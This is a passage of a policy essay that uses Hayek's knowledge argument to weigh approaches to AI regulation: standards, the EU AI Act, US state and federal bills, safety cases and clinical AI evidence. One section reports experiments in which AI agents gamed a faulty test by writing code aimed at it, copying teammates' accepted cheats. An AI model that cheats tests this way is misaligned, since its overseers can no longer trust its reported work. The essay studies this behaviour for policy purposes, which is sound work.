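A *design standard* specifies the measures a firm must take. For example, a regulator could require every medical chatbot to show the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain. A *performance standard* sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The regulator could require the chatbot to recognise at least 95 per cent of the emergencies in a set of test conversations. A *management-based standard* requires the firm to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. The pharmacy chain would have to work out how its chatbot could hurt people, decide what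 to do about it, and keep records showing that it carried out its plan.

| Kind of standard | What the regulator must know to write it | What the regulator must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which dangers matter, and which safeguard works against them in every setting the rule covers | Whether the safeguard is in place |
| Performance | Which result to measure, how good is good enough, and which test reflects real use | How the chatbot scores on the test, or what happened to its users |
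| Management-based | What a competent risk assessment has to cover | Whether the firm followed its plan and, under stricter versions, whether the plan was good enough |

An inspector can check the design standard in a minute by typing "chest pain", but writing it well is much harder. Hayek's argument is strongest against rules of this kind. The rule misses a customer who types that her arm feels heavy and she can't stop sweating. On a cardiology ward, where patients mention chest pain all day and have a nurse nearby, a chatbot would show the warning so often that patients would learn to ignore it.

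Even with a performance standard, the regulator needs some of this local knowledge to design the test. Suppose the chatbot recognises 99 per cent of emergencies that people describe in clear English and 80 per cent of those they describe vaguely or in a second language. If nine in ten test conversations are in clear English, it scores 97.1 per cent and passes. In a neighbourhood where only half the customers write that way, it recognises 89.5 per cent, which is too low to pass. The regulator also has to limit false alarms, because a chatbot that sends everybody to hospital would score 100 per cent. How much a false alarm matters depends on how far away the hospital is.

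Good tests may not exist for the most dangerous abilities of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensing private verifiers, argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. This is a serious obstacle to performance standards, but it isn't a problem of dispersed knowledge. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, leaving the decision to firms doesn't make it measurable.

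Management-based standards leave most deployment-specific knowledge with the firm, so they are the natural choice for a regulator who accepts Hayek's argument. Their weakness is that the firm has an interest in the outcome of its own risk assessment. The pharmacy chain knows its customers better than any official does, but if it pays for only part of the harm its chatbot causes, it gains by finding that the risks are small. A regulator can check whether the chain followed its plan without knowing much about chatbots, but that check gives little assurance that the chatbot is safe. To judge whether the plan is adequate, the regulator needs much of the knowledge that a performance standard would require.

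### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, combines all three kinds of standard. It distinguishes between the *provider* and the *deployer* of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. A firm can be a provider without having trained a model. The pharmacy chain would be the provider of its chatbot because it built the service and put its name on it.

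The Act places its heaviest duties on systems for uses it classes as high-risk. These uses include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The class also covers use in some products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers drew up this list from general knowledge about types of use, without looking at particular deployments.

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. Under this management-based standard, the provider must identify foreseeable risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, which is a performance standard without a numerical threshold. The requirement that people be able to oversee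 the system and stop it is a loose design standard.

All this depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The regulator therefore doesn't have to imagine every setting in which someone might use the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works in practice. Before first use, public bodies and some other deployers must also assess which groups of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, and notify the authority of the results. If a clinic took a chatbot sold for answering questions about opening hours and used it to triage emergency patients, the clinic would take over the provider's duties.

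The Act leaves most deployment-specific knowledge with firms and requires them to write some of it down. This works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. The Act has separate rules for such models, and the strictest depend on what a model can do, wherever it is used. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk.

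The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to specify what words such as "appropriate" require in practice. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, but it may use other methods if it can show that they satisfy the law. The standards are therefore uniform but not strictly compulsory, so a firm with unusual circumstances can depart from them. However, a small firm will often find it cheaper to follow a standard that suits it badly than to prove that another method satisfies the law.

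### Published frameworks in California and New York

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on regulating the most advanced models by having their developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are written policies for identifying and limiting severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such a framework from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, imposes a similar duty. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

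SB 53 is close to a pure management-based standard. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model's abilities as dangerous, explains what it will do when a model crosses them, and faces penalties if it breaks its published commitments. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025 to cover the largest companies, his office described its approach as "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

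SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required the state to know much more. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), it would have prohibited developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee the models' development. Enforcing that prohibition would have meant deciding how much risk is unreasonable and whether a particular model exceeds that level. Under SB 53, an official mainly compares what a company did with what it promised, which is far easier, though a company could keep all its promises and still have a weak framework.

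Both states' framework requirements concern catastrophic risks from the model itself, so they draw on *capability knowledge*, meaning knowledge of what a model can do wherever people use it. Officials would not learn from them whether the pharmacy's chatbot recognises a heart attack.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

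The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive of these standards. Its July 2026 version covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties begin at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Developers above these thresholds would have to publish a framework that meets the regulator's minimum requirements, but they would choose their own risk thresholds. An outside auditor would check every year whether they followed the framework. For developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending, licensed private verifiers would also assess whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it.

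In this version, a model is adequate if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating the risk mostly requires knowledge of the model's capabilities, but the benefits are spread over millions of uses, such as saving a programmer an afternoon or answering a parent's question about a child's fever. A verifier who applied the definition literally would face Hayek's problem in full, and rough estimates might not lead to much caution. For example, a 1 in 100 chance each year of an incident costing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the model had 100 million users, its benefits would outweigh that loss if each user gained slightly more than ten cents' worth a year.

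*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revision, published in November, added a federal minimum and a new category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to verify models. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

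The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing new models. A limit on inputs is close to the quantity controls that Hayek rejected. To set such a limit well, an official would need some idea of what society loses when models improve more slowly, and that knowledge is spread as widely as the models' benefits.

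A regulator with the power to block models may need to know a lot or a little, depending on who has to prove what. If release requires approval, a model stays blocked until the regulator knows enough to approve it. If developers can release a model unless the government stops it, the regulator must know enough to justify stopping it; otherwise the model goes ahead. The MONITOR Act takes the approval approach. The SAFE AI Act also includes emergency powers, which its sponsors describe in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An official can recognise some of these dangers without knowing much about ordinary use.

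Approval also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal oversight, warns that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It adds that with only about five leading laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government can send people into each of five companies, which Lange's planning board could never have done with every workshop in an economy.

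But an evaluator inside a laboratory learns little about the pharmacy chain, and the federal proposals mostly don't require that knowledge. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come from one of a few kinds of conduct, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed one customer a week for a year would not meet this definition, because the 52 deaths would be separate incidents.

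PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most deployers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July bill generally preserved states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. Dickinson's objection that officials cannot know local roads, weather and attitudes to risk is therefore a weak objection to the core of these bills, but it is still relevant to state rules on particular uses.

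### Safety cases

Regulators find it difficult to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate because the developer usually understands its model better than they do. One response is to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use "in a given operational context". The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator decides whether the system may go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

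A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an advanced model. The *objective* is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The *argument* is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities stay below certain red lines. The *evidence* includes test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The *scope* describes who can use the model, with what safeguards, and when the case expires. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools. If progress exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

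A safety case concerns one system, whereas a safety framework covers all of a company's advanced models and sets out how the company will manage their risks. In a safety case, the company must show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so makes this system safe enough. In effect, the regulator sets a performance standard, and the company has to work out how to show that it has met it.

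The method spread from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant obeying design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that those rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. This adds to Hayek's case against design standards. A minimum requirement leaves a firm free to do more, but a firm that has met every requirement may have little reason to use its own knowledge to look for dangers the rules don't cover.

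Buhl and colleagues conclude that it is more efficient to make developers identify adequate safety practices than to make the regulator do so. They note that AI expertise is concentrated in the leading companies, although several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build their own. Developers also have more information about their models than regulators do, and get it earlier. Some of their tacit knowledge may be hard to convey even if the law requires them to share it.

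This problem resembles Hayek's, but the relevant knowledge is private rather than widely dispersed. Buhl and colleagues use "developers" to mean the handful of organisations that train advanced models, not the many firms that build products on them, so the regulator knows whom to ask. However, a company may not be candid, and some of its know-how is hard to describe. Safety cases help with candour by putting the burden of proof on the company, but they don't remove the problem, since the company still chooses which evidence to gather.

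The regulator also has to be able to follow the argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so a regulator may approve a poor one, and it has more room to grant undue favours than it would under a clear rule. A regulator that never writes its own rules may also come to depend on industry for its understanding of safety. Critics of safety cases in other industries say the cases can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence about how well they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

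A safety case must show that a system is safe "in a given operational context", so writing one requires knowledge of the deployment. The developer of a general-purpose model typically releases it to anyone with an account, so it can't describe each user's circumstances. It can still argue that the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, because that doesn't depend on who the user is, but it can't argue in the same way that the model gives safe medical advice everywhere. The pharmacy chain could write a safety case for its own chatbot, since it knows which customers use it and whether a pharmacist is available to take over. But Buhl and colleagues list having few developers under the requirement among the conditions that favour safety cases. A regulator could review five long arguments carefully, but probably not thousands from pharmacies, clinics and insurers.

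### Rules on deployers alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which regulating only the uses of AI, and not the underlying AI models, can make products less safe. This approach may look like a sensible compromise with Hayek, since deployers know their own circumstances. But in the mathematical model, incentives can reduce safety even though everyone is fully informed.

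The model has a developer and a domain specialist, which adapts the developer's technology for a particular use, as the pharmacy chain does. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The two firms agree on how to share revenue. The developer then brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. In the simplest version revenue is *r*β₁, so a safer product earns more, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the developer receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

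Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue evenly. Without regulation, each firm adds safety until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. That happens at 0.25 each, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this, but the rule lets the developer stop spending on safety. The specialist then has to reach 0.4 alone, at a cost of 0.16, which still leaves it a profit of 0.04 from its revenue of 0.2. The developer receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it did before, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

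This strategy would have failed without the rule. If the developer had done nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. The rule guarantees that someone else will make up most of the shortfall, so the developer can safely cut back.

Laufer and colleagues use a minimum of 0.49 in their own example, and safety drops only slightly. If the firms split revenue evenly, the same formulas show safety falling for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. They prove that in this simple version, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak minimum lowers safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

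Safety minimums for both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product's safety doubles from its unregulated level, and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms wouldn't reach these levels on their own, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work while the other receives half of the resulting revenue. Each would therefore like the other to do more, and under the minimums both have to.

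These numbers depend on the assumptions that customers pay more for safety, that the specialist can replace whatever safety work the developer omits, and that the regulator can measure the result, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The pharmacy chain can add warnings and a pharmacist, but it may be unable to fix an AI model that invents drug interactions. If the chain would have to abandon the product without the developer's help, the developer has less freedom to cut back on safety work.

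Although nobody in the model lacks information, a real regulator would need some to avoid the trap. To set a minimum for specialists that can't backfire, it would have to know how safe their products would be without the minimum, which varies from one use to another. In an example with three specialists in different fields, Laufer and colleagues found that one uniform minimum lowered safety in two of the fields. Setting a minimum for the developer requires less local knowledge. In the two-firm example, requiring the developer to keep providing its current 0.25 would prevent the fall to 0.4. To set that requirement, the regulator would need to examine the developer's existing practice but not the pharmacy's customers.

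## Which knowledge about AI safety is local to a deployment

The first premise of the Hayekian argument against central AI standards is that using an AI system safely depends on knowledge specific to each deployment. If testers could learn everything that matters by examining the model, a regulator could ask them, just as Hayek was willing to ask experts about scientific facts.

### One alarm on two wards

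Suppose a hospital buys software that sounds an alarm when a patient seems to be developing a dangerous infection. Its *sensitivity* is 90 per cent, meaning it sounds the alarm for 90 of every 100 patients who have the infection. Its *specificity* is also 90 per cent, meaning it stays silent for 90 of every 100 patients who don't.

On a surgical ward, 1 per cent of patients have the infection. Among 1,000 patients, 10 are ill, and the alarm sounds for 9 of them. It also sounds for 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are right, or 8 per cent. In intensive care, 20 per cent of patients have the infection. The alarm sounds for 180 of the 200 who are ill and for 80 of the other 800, so 180 of 260 alarms are right, or 69 per cent. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

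Share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Nurses on the surgical ward have to answer 12 alarms to find one ill patient, so they may soon stop hurrying. The same product is safe to rely on in one ward and close to useless in the other, and nobody could discover this by testing the software alone.

The formula itself, however, is general rather than local knowledge. A nurse who knows the ward well but has never seen the formula may expect a "90 per cent accurate" alarm to be right nine times in ten when it sounds. A hospital can also report the local fact, the share of its patients who are ill, in a single line. Using the alarm well requires someone to combine the formula with that fact, and in this example an official could do so as well as the hospital.

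### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Real alarms are harder to judge, because their sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

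Researchers often measure such a model's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Part of that gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis rather than from anything specific to Michigan. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted. In effect, the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Experts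 can settle how to define sepsis once for everyone, so this part of the failure is weak evidence that the relevant knowledge is local.

Later work at several sites is better evidence. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7 per cent, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between sites.

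In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

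| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed for an alert | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

An official who knew only how common sepsis was at each site would have underestimated the share of MetroHealth's alerts that were right. Sepsis was less than half as common there as at Michigan. If nothing else had differed, the formula implies that about 6 per cent of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. The actual figure was 20 per cent, higher than at Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth.

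Some of the likely reasons are very specific. The model does better when patients arrive with sepsis than when they develop it during a long stay, and Michigan and Oregon treat more of the complicated cases. It also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which some hospitals obtain faster than others. For this reason, Michigan had no usable score for 30 per cent of its sepsis cases, compared with 10 per cent at Emory.

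If a regulator required every hospital to raise an alert at a score of 30, Michigan would therefore catch well under 60 per cent of its cases, and Emory would answer more false alarms than it needs to. The right measure of success also depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. If Michigan's nurses visited a patient after every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would check 69 alerts for each case they found, compared with 8 if they only wanted to know whom to watch for the rest of the stay.

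Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give a general reason to expect such results in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that patients differ between places, that clinicians measure the same thing in different ways, and that both change over time. In one of their examples, a model predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, weight and other such respects, and whose scans were done on similar machines with similar urgency, the AUC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from details such as which scanner the hospital used. Few radiographers would think of these details as safety information, and officials would rarely think to ask for them.

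The premise therefore holds for medical alarms, at least as an objection to a rule that fixes one setting for all hospitals. But the four health systems also used one protocol to answer the same question, and their results could be compared even though they differed from hospital to hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients before relying on it, and a regulator could make that a uniform rule without knowing any of the results.

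### What users do with good advice

A language model's advice helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such advice in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of medical training see most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a language model that read their notes as they typed and offered unprompted advice, and 51 to work as usual. Across 9,691 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of those whose officers had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the model but was compatible with no effect.

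An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not clinically justified.

A regulator who tested only the model would have learned that it gives sound advice, but little about whether patients recover. How staff respond to the advice is knowledge local to the deployment. A follower of Hayek could add that the officers may have had good reasons the panel couldn't see, such as a patient being unable to afford the recommended drug.

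The trial also contains evidence against the premise. The estimated effect on treatment failure differed little between the 16 clinics, and it favoured the model at 14 of them. The clinics belonged to one company and used the same software, and the estimate for any single clinic was very uncertain. Still, the similar results across clinics contrast with those of the sepsis model, whose performance varied greatly between hospitals. A single trial may be enough to establish some facts about users for many similar clinics.

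According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), many tests of medical chatbots for the public present one message and require the model to choose a letter for the level of urgency. In ordinary use, the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, such as whether an inhaler helped, and the patient can reply. A test that forbids such questions may fail a chatbot that would have reached the right answer, or pass one that real patients would confuse. Clinicians also disagreed about the right answers. In a small audit of disputed cases, the clinician's own opinion fell within the benchmark's accepted range less than half the time. Moving the decision from a regulator to a hospital wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because hospital doctors disagree too.

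### Agents that copy one another

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, models that use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent's setting therefore includes the other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to test whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

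In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier submissions and labelled each as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

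Small details of the setting had large effects. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated if their instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted when it passed the visible tests, and 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence. When the file had no labels, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. When the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

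The model's weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout, so testing one agent on its own would have missed most of the problem. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because people outside a setting may still understand behaviour that depends on it. Vaid discovered the pattern by experiment at a business school, without visiting any firm that uses agents. "Agents often copy accepted cheats" is a general finding, and a laboratory could add teams of agents to its tests before release. The local knowledge is whether a firm's shared files contain a cheat, who can see those files, and what the firm's software accepts.

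The effect also varied by model. Vaid used a single OpenAI model for the first 14 experiments, and later found the same effect in other OpenAI models and two small open-weight ones. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers may therefore be able to remove much of this hazard for every customer at once. However, Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and it isn't clear how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work.

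### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument, mainly about misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). A phishing email tells someone that a deadline is close and that they must click on a link. The wording need not be malicious, because the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model drafting the email never receives. A developer could stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also shut out honest businesses.

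They reason similarly about biological weapons. Most of what a would-be attacker might ask concerns ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. Disinformation doesn't require false statements, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add a misleading frame afterwards. In each case, the model doesn't have the information that separates good use from bad.

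That information is local, but in the phishing example the criminal has it. The people who run email systems are the next best placed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences there, such as scanners and shared lists of dangerous addresses, which pool reports in one place. They also think that companies hosting models are better at spotting misuse afterwards than a model is at judging single requests, because a company can look at hundreds of requests from one account. So although their argument starts from the importance of context, they suggest requiring every host to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

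The argument also has limits. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and they exclude bad medical and legal advice, where they see value in studying models directly. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to any blanket rule about where precautions belong. It argues that some precautions work best in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that deciding which takes judgement.

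### Knowledge of what a model can do

Narayanan and Kapoor do think experts should test the newest models to find out what they allow an attacker to do, as an early warning. One example is a complete computer attack, in which a system reads a victim's social media pages, writes a convincing email, takes over an account, copies data out and hides the traces. Whether a model can do all this is capability knowledge. The answer is the same for a bank in Ohio and a clinic in Nairobi, and neither is likely to discover it by using the model for its own work.

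Knowledge of what a model can do is close to what Hayek called scientific knowledge. It is less stable than the melting point of tin, because people keep finding better tools and prompts, and because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Some of it is also dispersed, since someone outside the laboratories may find a technique that none of them has tried, but once that person publishes the technique, it works for everybody.

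A firm's experience with its own customers is a bad guide to rare dangers. Suppose 10,000 firms offer the same model to 10,000 customers each, and one customer in a million wants to use it to make a weapon. That is 100 people among 100 million customers, so each firm has about a 1 per cent chance of serving even one of them. About 99 firms in 100 could truthfully report that none of their customers had ever been dangerous, even though the 10,000 firms together were serving 100 would-be attackers.

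A regulator can't judge how likely a disaster is from a model's capabilities alone. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and the skill to keep cells alive, and an attacker may fail at any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study for comparing a language model with the internet only as a source of information, without asking whether AI could help someone with these later steps. They want testers to measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. They judged that open models in 2024 added little to attackers' ability to find software flaws, but added substantially to their ability to make intimate images of people without consent. Those judgements date quickly as models improve, but the knowledge the regulator lacks is again held by biologists, police forces and security specialists, not by the hospitals and banks that use the model.

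A few laboratories often hold the relevant results before anyone else has access to the model, and in some cases the results may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer has little reason to build the best possible hacking system from its own model. If the system works and the developer can't prevent others from doing the same, it has to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product, so it is better off not finding out. They would therefore give the testing to outsiders, though they warn that outsiders' funding can bias them as well. Hayek's preference for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" helps little here, because the developer is in that position and has an incentive not to acquire the knowledge.

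### Whether the person on the spot knows

Local knowledge also has to be accurate to be useful. Hayek assumed that the shipper could recognise a half-empty steamer, but it can be much harder for people to recognise how an AI system is affecting their own work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the research organisation METR of 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, even though the programmers were free not to use it.

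Distant experts made worse predictions than the programmers did. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent, both further from the truth. The result is a reason to trust a controlled comparison over the impressions of either officials or people on the spot.

The slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for programmers from the first study and by 4 per cent for newly recruited ones, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably speeds up such programmers, but it considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

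Their impressions may still be too generous. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

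Speed ought to be easier to judge than safety, because a programmer can time a task, while a clinic that uses an AI system never sees how its patients would have done without it. Serious harm is also rare. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions across all 16 clinics, or about two per clinic. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest effect on such events would have required more than 100,000 patients. No single clinic could have learned from its own experience whether the system was preventing deaths or causing them.

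Hospitals can study their own results, as Michigan did with the first sepsis model, but many don't. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 61 per cent of American hospitals using predictive models check their accuracy locally and 44 per cent check for bias, and that hospitals with more money check more often. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model. Each had free access to its own records, and several published studies had already found that version inadequate. Wong and colleagues later found the second version better on every measure at all four of their sites.

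Hospitals know their patients, but they also depend on outsiders for much of what they need to know about the software. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81 per cent of hospitals in a 2025 survey used AI. About a third used it to write discharge summaries, and two-thirds of those relied entirely on the company that supplied their records system, which knows how the software works.

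Even within a single firm, it may be that no one combines the two kinds of knowledge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) applies Hayek's essay to software companies. A programmer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but see this as a technical compromise. A manager who would immediately see that the delay affects privacy may not know about it. Gogoll argues that companies have nothing like a price to bring such facts together, and that the people who hold them may not recognise their importance. On this account, decentralisation doesn't automatically put dispersed knowledge to use.

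### Sorting hazards by the knowledge they need

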